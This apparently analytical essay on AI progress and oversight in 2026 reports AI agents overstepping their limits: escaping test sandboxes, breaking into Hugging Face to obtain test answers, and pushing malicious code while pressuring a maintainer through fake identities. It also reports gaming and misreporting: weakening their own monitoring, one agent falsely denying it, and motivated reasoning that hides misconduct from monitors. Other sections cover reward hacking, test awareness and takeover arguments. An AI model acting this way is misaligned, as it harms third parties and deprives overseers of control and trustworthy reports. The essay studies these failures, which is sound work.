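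Preventing an explosion doesn't guarantee that oversight keeps up. Li and colleagues construct a case in which developers move more and more of the workforce to oversight, until almost nobody works on capability. Capability then grows at a steady exponential rate, but the returns to oversight research are so poor that the ratio still falls to zero. Nobody has measured λ and β for oversight research, so we don't know which rows of the table are closest to reality.

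### What AI agents did in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give more direct evidence of how well control is working. In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them in a closed environment with no direct internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a way onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

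*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over five days. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. Its security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's security team also noticed unusual activity.

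OpenAI thinks the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Another explanation is that the test was largely to blame, because it called for hacking and ran without the usual filters. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the incident. That is reassuring for customers, but developers run their most capable models internally first, often without those safeguards.

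The break-in was one of several incidents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described another a day earlier, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

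In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In two other cases, described in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

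*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most caused no known real-world harm. We can't turn that total into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents completed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also posted public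 messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the exercise.

Errors in the exercise explain part of what happened. Mythos 5 tried a forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs in which the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs with correct instructions. Mythos 5 had also written that the people it was targeting were simulated, so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise.

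### Whether Mythos 5 mistook a real person for a simulation

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's October follow-up. They restarted the worst run just before the attack and simulated everything that followed. The model resumed from a written summary of its earlier work, to which they added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

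With about four pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet even with all 16 pieces, it attacked in every observed run, so a lack of evidence can't explain the behaviour. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, the model found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid reasons only for the conclusion that would make the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. Anthropic found a similar bias in other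 incidents involving its models, along with a willingness to take harmful actions to achieve a narrow goal.

An AI agent's motivated reasoning weakens oversight because people and automated monitors often judge the agent by its written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

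They also suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. If so, asking a model how it would act is a poor way to predict its behavior.

### Whether better training is closing the gap

Training can carry over to new situations, at least in some experiments. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how often they misbehaved. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits.

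This suggests models learn more from the reasons for good behaviour than from practising answers to a particular test. But fictional dilemmas are much simpler than a days-long hacking task, and Mythos 5 gave good answers about an attack it later carried out.

The newest Claude models do much better than Mythos 5 on AISI's larger test. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

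| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
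| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Attempts became rarer in the Claude models released after Mythos 5, but rose from 0% to 7% to 32% across three OpenAI models. GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles that a more capable model might have overcome.

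Both trends are harder to interpret because models sometimes suspect they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave better when it believes the situation is real. Newer Claude models might instead behave worse when they don't suspect a test. They suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

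XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out test awareness as a cause. Suppose Opus 5 was as prone to attack as Mythos 5, except that it never attacked when it recognised a test. It would have had to recognise the test in more than 98% of runs to bring the attack rate from 60% down to 1%. Training therefore probably explains some of the improvement. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so nobody can be sure how often this happened.

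The replay of the July incident is more worrying. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in the 100 exercises, but in the replay, where they started from Mythos 5's summary, both often continued the attack. They may be much better at rejecting a harmful plan at the start than at abandoning one already under way. Opus 5.5 didn't attack in the replay either, though Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected a test.

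Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team studies what happens inside models, which could eventually reveal whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. So far, the evidence shows that training can greatly reduce a known kind of misbehaviour, but not that the improvement extends to untested situations.

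### Two warnings about losing control

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that the training process rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading.

Suppose a model can earn full marks on a hard programming task either by solving it, which works 30% of the time, or by writing something that only looks right, which fools the grader 40% of the time. Training strengthens whatever scores higher, so it strengthens faking. If a better grader is fooled only 20% of the time, solving the task becomes the better strategy. But if the tasks then get harder and real attempts succeed only 10% of the time, faking scores higher again. Graders therefore have to keep improving as developers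 give their models harder work.

The Hugging Face incident fits this pattern, since the models tried to get the answers to their test instead of solving it as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect that training that favours finishing tasks caused Mythos 5's behaviour, but they call their evidence indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained it.

A takeover requires much more than cheating. Models would have to benefit from weakening human control across many tasks, be able to weaken it, and succeed before people stopped them. The two cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened their monitoring come closest to this, but the agents' reasons are unclear and OpenAI found out. The incidents support Christiano's account of what training rewards much more strongly than his three-year estimate.

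The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a "loss-of-control transition", after which AI systems achieve their objectives whatever people want. He also describes an earlier transition, when the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem, and says most people he talks to think that point has passed. In *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels quotes Russell on this earlier transition but presents the loss of control itself as having already begun, which is a stronger claim than the quoted remarks support.

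If so, people could still go back. Suppose loss of control is four years away and solving the control problem will take six. Halving the pace of AI development would leave eight years, which is enough. Russell fears that competition will prevent companies from slowing down, so the race is the main reason the earlier transition is dangerous. His evidence for its timing is informal, since nobody knows how long either would take. He also says that people in the companies admit they aren't really working on the control problem, which seems to conflict with the alignment research that Anthropic publishes.

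### Whether detected failures lead to correction

The most hopeful reading of the 2026 incidents is that people found the failures and are fixing them. AISI is tightening internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. OpenAI accepted slower research to put stricter controls on its systems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic brought in METR to examine incidents independently. In the Hugging Face and AISI cases, staff were able to stop the agents once they knew what was happening.

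This process depends on how many failures people miss. Suppose a developer's agents cause 1,000 serious failures in a year and the developer detects 90% of them. The next year, better training halves the number of failures, but the remaining ones are harder to spot and the developer detects only half. Detected failures fall from 900 to 250, which looks like excellent progress, but missed failures rise from 100 to 250.

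Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how difficult detection already is. In July, the company disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 records of past tests, but the scan left out some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which the company found among the omitted tests in August.

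Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is encouraging, but four cases are too few to measure how reliable the search is. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have about a one in sixteen chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search.

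People could not have done this review, because at five minutes per record, 9.2 million records would take one person about 400 working years. AI can therefore make oversight grow with capability, which is the main reason to doubt that the gap must keep widening. But when Claude checks Claude, the reviewer may share the faults of the model it checks. If both are misled by the same bad argument that a target is simulated, adding more copies of the reviewer won't catch the error.

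Correction works best for failures that leave obvious traces and do damage that people can repair. It becomes less reliable as models get better at recognising tests or produce more convincing justifications for what they do. Developers then need protections that work even if nobody spots the failure, such as limits on what an agent can reach. AISI (2026) says its own tests must likewise prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Limits on access are harder to keep outside a laboratory, because an agent that can't reach a company's email, accounts or customer records can do much less of the company's work.

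## Whether society can absorb AI gradually

The time people have to find and fix problems with AI agents depends partly on how quickly companies, hospitals and governments start using them. If these organisations move slowly, ordinary life could change at a pace institutions can handle, even if AI models improve very fast.

### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for a manageable path in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a better AI model changes society only after people have built products with it, learned to use them and reorganised their work. In a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan said each of these stages has its own speed limits.

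| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and risky uses need care |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

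Products lag behind models because businesses need reliability. A model that gets 99% of steps right will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. To finish 99% of such jobs, it can make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

Narayanan's figures from 2025 show why adoption matters. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which works out to a gain of about 25% in the hours when people used AI. At the top of the range, a model that helped twice as much would raise the overall gain from 0.875% to 1.75%. Using the existing model for half of all working hours would raise it to 12.5%.

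Adaptation is usually the slowest stage. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and the work inside them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. If a hospital needs five years to change its procedures, releasing new models every three months instead of every six won't speed up that change.

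Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn from use, as self-driving cars did over decades.

Sufficiently capable AI might do some of this slow work itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that future systems could adapt to each organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. That would shorten the product and early adoption stages most, and do less to speed up approvals and liability rules, which are slow because people have to agree.

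### What Narayanan and Kapoor now concede

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to transform the economy over decades. They thought people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In a talk, Narayanan concluded that society had work to do on catastrophic risks but was on track.

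Their November 2026 statement, written with Rishi Bommasani, expresses more worry. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it regularly. They now say that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". None of the four theses summarizing their position gives a timescale.

They still maintain that the pace depends on how quickly people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when someone has a dangerous model.

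Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while others reply that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply but also ask how to make trials faster, for example by doing more of the testing on computers.

This weakens their case for a slow transition, because it shows that people can remove some of the speed limits and often have good reasons to. A regulator that learned to approve drugs in one year instead of ten would save many lives, but it would have less time to notice a mistake. So the speed limits are reliable only where someone wants to keep them.

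### What adoption and jobs show so far

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to AI, from diffusion, which depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI first released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

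The guide also dismissed ChatGPT's early growth because its user count had apparently only doubled in the following year, from 100 million to 200 million. That argument is much weaker now that OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users. But user counts still don't show how much of their work people do differently.

Employment figures come closer to measuring that. US white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). The country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicts. This shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

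Companies that shrink by not hiring are changing gradually, so the figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The researchers name AI as a possible cause, but its role is less clear. When the decline began in April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and few companies had reorganised anything around it. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. AI could explain more of the recent decline than of its beginning.

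Call centres are a better test, because answering customers' questions is close to what chatbots already do. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, as Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). At that rate of decline, about 2% a year, the number of jobs would take 36 years to halve. In the Philippines, contact centres and similar businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's association, cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026).

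The overall decline has been gradual so far, but it still hurts the workers affected. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

Utah is trying to introduce AI prescribing slowly. In October 2026, the state let an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

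This fits the normal-technology account well, because a public authority chose a low-risk use and made each relaxation of the rules depend on experience. However, the stages are measured in patients rather than months, so a service with 50 new patients a day would pass through both in ten days. Even 500 prescriptions without a serious error would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about one in 170, which may be acceptable for acne cream but would be far too high for heart drugs.

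Forecasts that AI will soon eliminate a profession have a poor record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would do the job better within five years. According to Narayanan, official projections by 2025 showed radiology growing for decades, even though he knew of no ability at which radiologists clearly outperformed AI.

None of this shows that change will stay slow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that the adoption data "cut both ways". Weak economic effects could mean that AI is spreading slowly, or that productivity is following a *J-curve*, stalling while companies reorganise and then rising steeply. Electricity, for example, produced no measurable productivity gain for decades.

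### A flaw in encryption and its repair

A manageable path also requires people to correct mistakes in time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Much of this protection relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. In RSA, one of the most common methods, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone who could work out the two primes from that result could read the messages. The companies did not say which methods the weaknesses affect.

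The two companies first told the US government in private. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) advised the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Eight large technology companies backed the advice, and British officials confirmed the discovery but saw "no immediate threat". Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common cryptographic methods.

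Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings and now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Several conditions made this response possible:

- The companies that found the weaknesses wanted to help fix them, and they apparently found them before anyone had used them in an attack.
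- A replacement already existed. The US standards institute, NIST, had published post-quantum standards in 2024 because of the threat from quantum computers, and they rest on different mathematics.
- Officials could announce the remedy without revealing the attack. "Switch to the new standard" tells a bank what to do and tells a thief very little.
- Most of the repair consists of software updates, and a few large companies can make many of them for everyone else.

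The second condition was met partly by luck. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2015, there would have been no finished standard to switch to. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the best measure of readiness is *agility*, the ability to replace any algorithm quickly, rather than faith in a particular one. Agility is a good example of what Kapoor and colleagues mean by resilience, because it helps no matter what the next weakness is.

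Even a switch to quantum-resistant encryption leaves some data exposed. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that foreign governments already collect encrypted messages to read later, and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure. If an attacker learns to break the old encryption in 2030, a hospital's switch in 2027 protects everything it sends from then on, but the attacker can still read a medical file intercepted in 2026.

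Smaller organisations will also be slower to install security updates. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak points out that many hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff to do this. He still expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, because AI agents could do this tedious work cheaply.

Biological threats lack most of these conditions. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Suppose infections double every five days and a vaccine takes 100 days, including 30 for design. Infections would grow about a millionfold before the vaccine arrived. If AI made design instant, they would still grow about 16,000-fold in the remaining 70 days.

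People also can't switch to a different immune system the way a bank switches to a different algorithm. Announcing a remedy may reveal the threat, since an order for a vaccine names the disease. Attackers face physical obstacles too, because they need materials and equipment and have to avoid detection. Barak therefore sees restrictions on the weapons information AI models provide mainly as a way to gain time to improve virus detection, protective equipment and screening of DNA orders.

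### AI that its developers use first

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI research can skip most of the stages they describe. As Chan and colleagues point out, developers use new systems internally first, can put an improved one to work almost immediately, and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. They don't have to persuade customers, and they know their own work better than any software supplier could. The users are a few thousand specialists at companies that stand to gain enormously. AI's share of Anthropic's research rose from 1% to 26% in five months, far faster than factories adopted electricity.

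Narayanan responded to this in September 2026, when Anthropic published that figure. He argued that delegating tasks, automating them and making faster progress are different things. Many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people, and their users have seen no clear improvement. He expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify, leaving people with the essential work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He also warned that AI-led research could narrow science, because everyone would get ideas from the same few models.

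Tests of open-ended research support him for now. Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to do such research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether leading models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled suggests that AI doesn't have to do whole projects alone to speed up research.

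Narayanan also addresses what would happen if the tests stopped supporting him. He thinks the remaining human work keeps people in control, and that "full" recursive self-improvement, with no people in the loop, could end that control. He thinks regulating such a closed loop would be better than limiting compute. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, he and Kapoor had already conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. The safety of the gradual path therefore depends partly on a rule that the US Congress has not passed and that competing developers have reasons to resist.

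Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the limits on AI's power are mostly external, so AI can't remove them by improving itself. This is convincing for benefits, since patients would still have to wait for trials even if a superhuman model designed a thousand drugs in a week. It is much less convincing for harm, because an attacker doesn't need the victim to adopt anything. The guide says that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the public could use them. Anthropic and OpenAI also used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses. If a less responsible developer had found them first, banks' slow adoption of AI would not have protected anyone.

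Slow institutions can make such harm worse. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei compares relying on today's policy institutions to seeking military aid from trees. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law will delay bad uses of AI that require its permission, but it will also take three years to fund a defence.

### Gradual change that ends badly

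Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose their influence over society through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. This challenges the assumption made so far that gradual change is safer because it leaves time to respond.

They first explain why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but these institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, fight, buy things and create. A government that mistreats its workers loses revenue and may face a general strike. Such a strike would stop a country where people do 90% of the work, but most things would carry on in one where AI does 95% of it.

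Competition drives each step. A company that keeps people in jobs AI can do better loses business to one that replaces them, and a country that forbids replacing them may fall behind its neighbours. The effects reinforce one another. Companies with little need for workers can lobby for laws that favour AI, while a culture made largely by AI may make those laws seem natural. By the time most people object, they may have lost the power to influence these decisions. In that case, society would have crossed a threshold gradually, with no identifiable date.

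States funded by oil are the closest precedent. Their governments depend less on their citizens because they need less tax revenue, and many are undemocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens. Pensioners also have plenty of political influence despite doing little paid work, though they live among working people who expect to become pensioners themselves.

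Kulveit and colleagues doubt the common objection that well-aligned AI would prevent the problem because everyone could have an AI adviser to look after their interests and warn them in time. A company's AI can faithfully serve the company by replacing its staff, and the staff's own advisers can explain the danger without giving them any power to stop it. The objection would work only if people kept some power that doesn't come from their labour, such as votes that count or part ownership of AI.

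Barak makes the democratic case when discussing the related fear that AI will create a permanent underclass. He thinks this is untenable while democracy survives, because a government would have to act if AI were hurting most of its voters. But he worries about whether democracy will survive. Courts and legislatures are adopting AI more slowly than the executive, and AI systems working as officials would not resign, leak or blow the whistle if a government told them to pursue its opponents. If the arrival of AGI goes badly, he guesses it will be "death by 1,000 cuts", with no single cause.

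Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to consist increasingly of controlling AI, which would leave people in charge. They may be right, but only if the people doing that work can still refuse what the AI proposes. Kulveit and colleagues have identified real incentives, but they haven't shown how much influence people lose as their share of the work falls, or that people couldn't win it back. Their argument is therefore a reason to protect votes and ownership early rather than a forecast.

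### Skills that do not come back

People who control AI also need the skill to judge its work, and they may lose that skill by relying on AI. In June 2026, *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* modelled this as a ball that can settle in either of two valleys. A revised version from September, *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026), explains the mechanism more clearly.

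Let *z* be people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, from 0 to 1, and *s* the amount of exploring they do for themselves, such as diagnosing faults and testing ideas. AI assistance *a*, also from 0 to 1, replaces some of this exploring:

*s = s₀ − αa*

where *s₀* is how much people explore without AI and α is how strongly AI replaces it. Skill then changes according to

*dz/dt = ηsz²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z*

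The first term is learning through practice, at a rate set by η, and the second is the decay of unused skill, at a rate set by ρ. The square in the first term means that people with some skill learn more from an hour of practice than people with almost none, because they have mentors, routines and earlier knowledge to build on.

Battu's example uses *s₀* = 0.85, α = 0.6, η = 4 and ρ = 1. With these values, skill stops changing at a stable high level and at an unstable threshold below it.

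| AI assistance (*a*) | Threshold | Stable high level of skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| above 0.583 | none | none: skill declines towards 0 |

Assistance can rise halfway up the scale and cost experts only a quarter of their skill. A little more removes the high level altogether.

Beginners are at risk much earlier. With assistance at 0.5, an expert who starts at 0.9 settles at 0.71, but a trainee who starts at 0.2 is below the threshold and loses even that initial skill. Without AI, the same trainee would have reached 0.95. This matters more if companies are also hiring fewer junior staff, as American employment figures suggest, because today's trainees would be the ones checking AI's work in twenty years.

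Skill can decline slowly even after AI assistance crosses the threshold. Suppose unused skill halves every two years. With assistance at 0.6, just past the threshold, skill takes about 75 years to fall from 0.7 to 0.2, compared with about seven years under complete reliance on AI.

Giving up AI may not be enough to restore lost skill. In the same example, skill would recover by itself once people stopped using AI, unless it had fallen below 0.05, which would take about 15 years of complete reliance. If people explored less to begin with (*s₀* = 0.6), that threshold would be 0.21, and skill would fall below it in under four years of complete reliance. People would then need retraining or protected practice to raise their skill above the threshold again.

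Battu also explains why people might rely on AI too much even if they understood the danger. Users get the whole benefit of finishing today's work faster, but their loss of skill also harms colleagues and successors, who would have learned from their reasoning.

Battu's numbers are illustrative and were not fitted to data. The threshold also depends on the assumption that skill is hard to rebuild from a low base. If beginners learned fastest, people would recover smoothly once they used less AI. If α is negative, using AI builds skill. This would describe a tool that asks users for their own diagnosis first, offers competing explanations and makes them choose. The same AI model could therefore build or erode skill depending on the product it is used in.

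Battu proposes an experiment to test the idea. Researchers would bring groups of workers to the same final level of AI assistance, some after long periods of heavier use, and then give them all an unfamiliar problem to solve without AI. If the groups did equally well, past reliance would not matter and the model would be unnecessary.

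## What evidence would show that a threshold is near

Battu's experiment could reveal a threshold in human skill before a whole profession crossed it. The equivalent for AI development would be an *early-warning indicator*, a measurement that should change before a threshold is crossed. To be useful, the indicator has to differ between a stable path and a dangerous one, and someone who can act has to see the difference in time.

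### What to measure

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measurements of research and development (R&D) at AI companies, including test scores, staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time. Benchmarks provide some evidence about how much of the research AI could do, but much less about the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

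In September, Chan and colleagues urged governments to consider making companies report such measurements, because much of the data exists only inside the companies. Current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI's use in internal research or don't specify which indicators to report.

The tables below draw on both papers. Neither has a separate list for unchecked power, so the third table starts from Chan and colleagues' point that checks on power fail once one actor can vastly outthink the others.

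For self-sustaining acceleration of AI research:

| Indicator | If the path is stable | If a threshold is near | Who holds the data | How late the signal comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Falls at a steady yearly rate | Falls faster and faster | Developers; outsiders can estimate it for released models | Months, since someone has to train and test the models first |
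| Share of research AI does with little supervision | Levels off | Keeps rising, including on the hardest tasks | Developers | Early, but doesn't show whether progress is faster |
| Share of compute that runs AI researchers | Roughly constant | Rises quickly | Developers | Early, but has other possible causes |

For loss of human oversight:

| Indicator | If the path is stable | If a threshold is near | Who holds the data | How late the signal comes |
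|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sabotage that oversight catches | Stays high as models improve | Falls with each new model | Developers | Early, because it is a rehearsal |
| Actions AI may take without approval | List grows after successful tests | List grows because reviewers can't keep up | Developers | Early |
| Defects in AI's work | Reviewers find them quickly | More surface after the work is in use | Developers | Late |
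| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Rare, and no more frequent per task | More frequent or more serious per task | Developers | Late, and some attempts go unnoticed |

For unchecked power:

| Indicator | If the path is stable | If a threshold is near | Who holds the data | How late the signal comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | Steady or shrinking | Grows from one model to the next | Public for released models only | Late, by as long as the leader keeps models internal |
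| People who must agree to a major training run | Many, some of them independent | A handful who answer to one person | Developers and governments | Early |
| What happens when a court or regulator says no | The developer complies | The developer carries on | Mostly public | Very late |

Few of these indicators mean much alone. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, so the number of researchers at a company might keep growing until shortly before it needs hardly any. Greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions is much more worrying if defects in its work are also increasing.

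Companies have reasons to keep some of the best indicators private. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate information about AI's role in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's strategy. They suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, perhaps for release as industry-wide totals.

Even with all the data, someone has to decide what number should trigger action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises the 14 measurements because some change only after the harm has begun and none has a clear cutoff for how much automation is too much.

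### The lines companies have drawn

According to Cotra's summary, the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force since July 2026 sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when it observes, or expects to observe, capabilities improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. The threshold can serve as an early warning because the company doesn't have to wait for the rate to double or prove what caused it.

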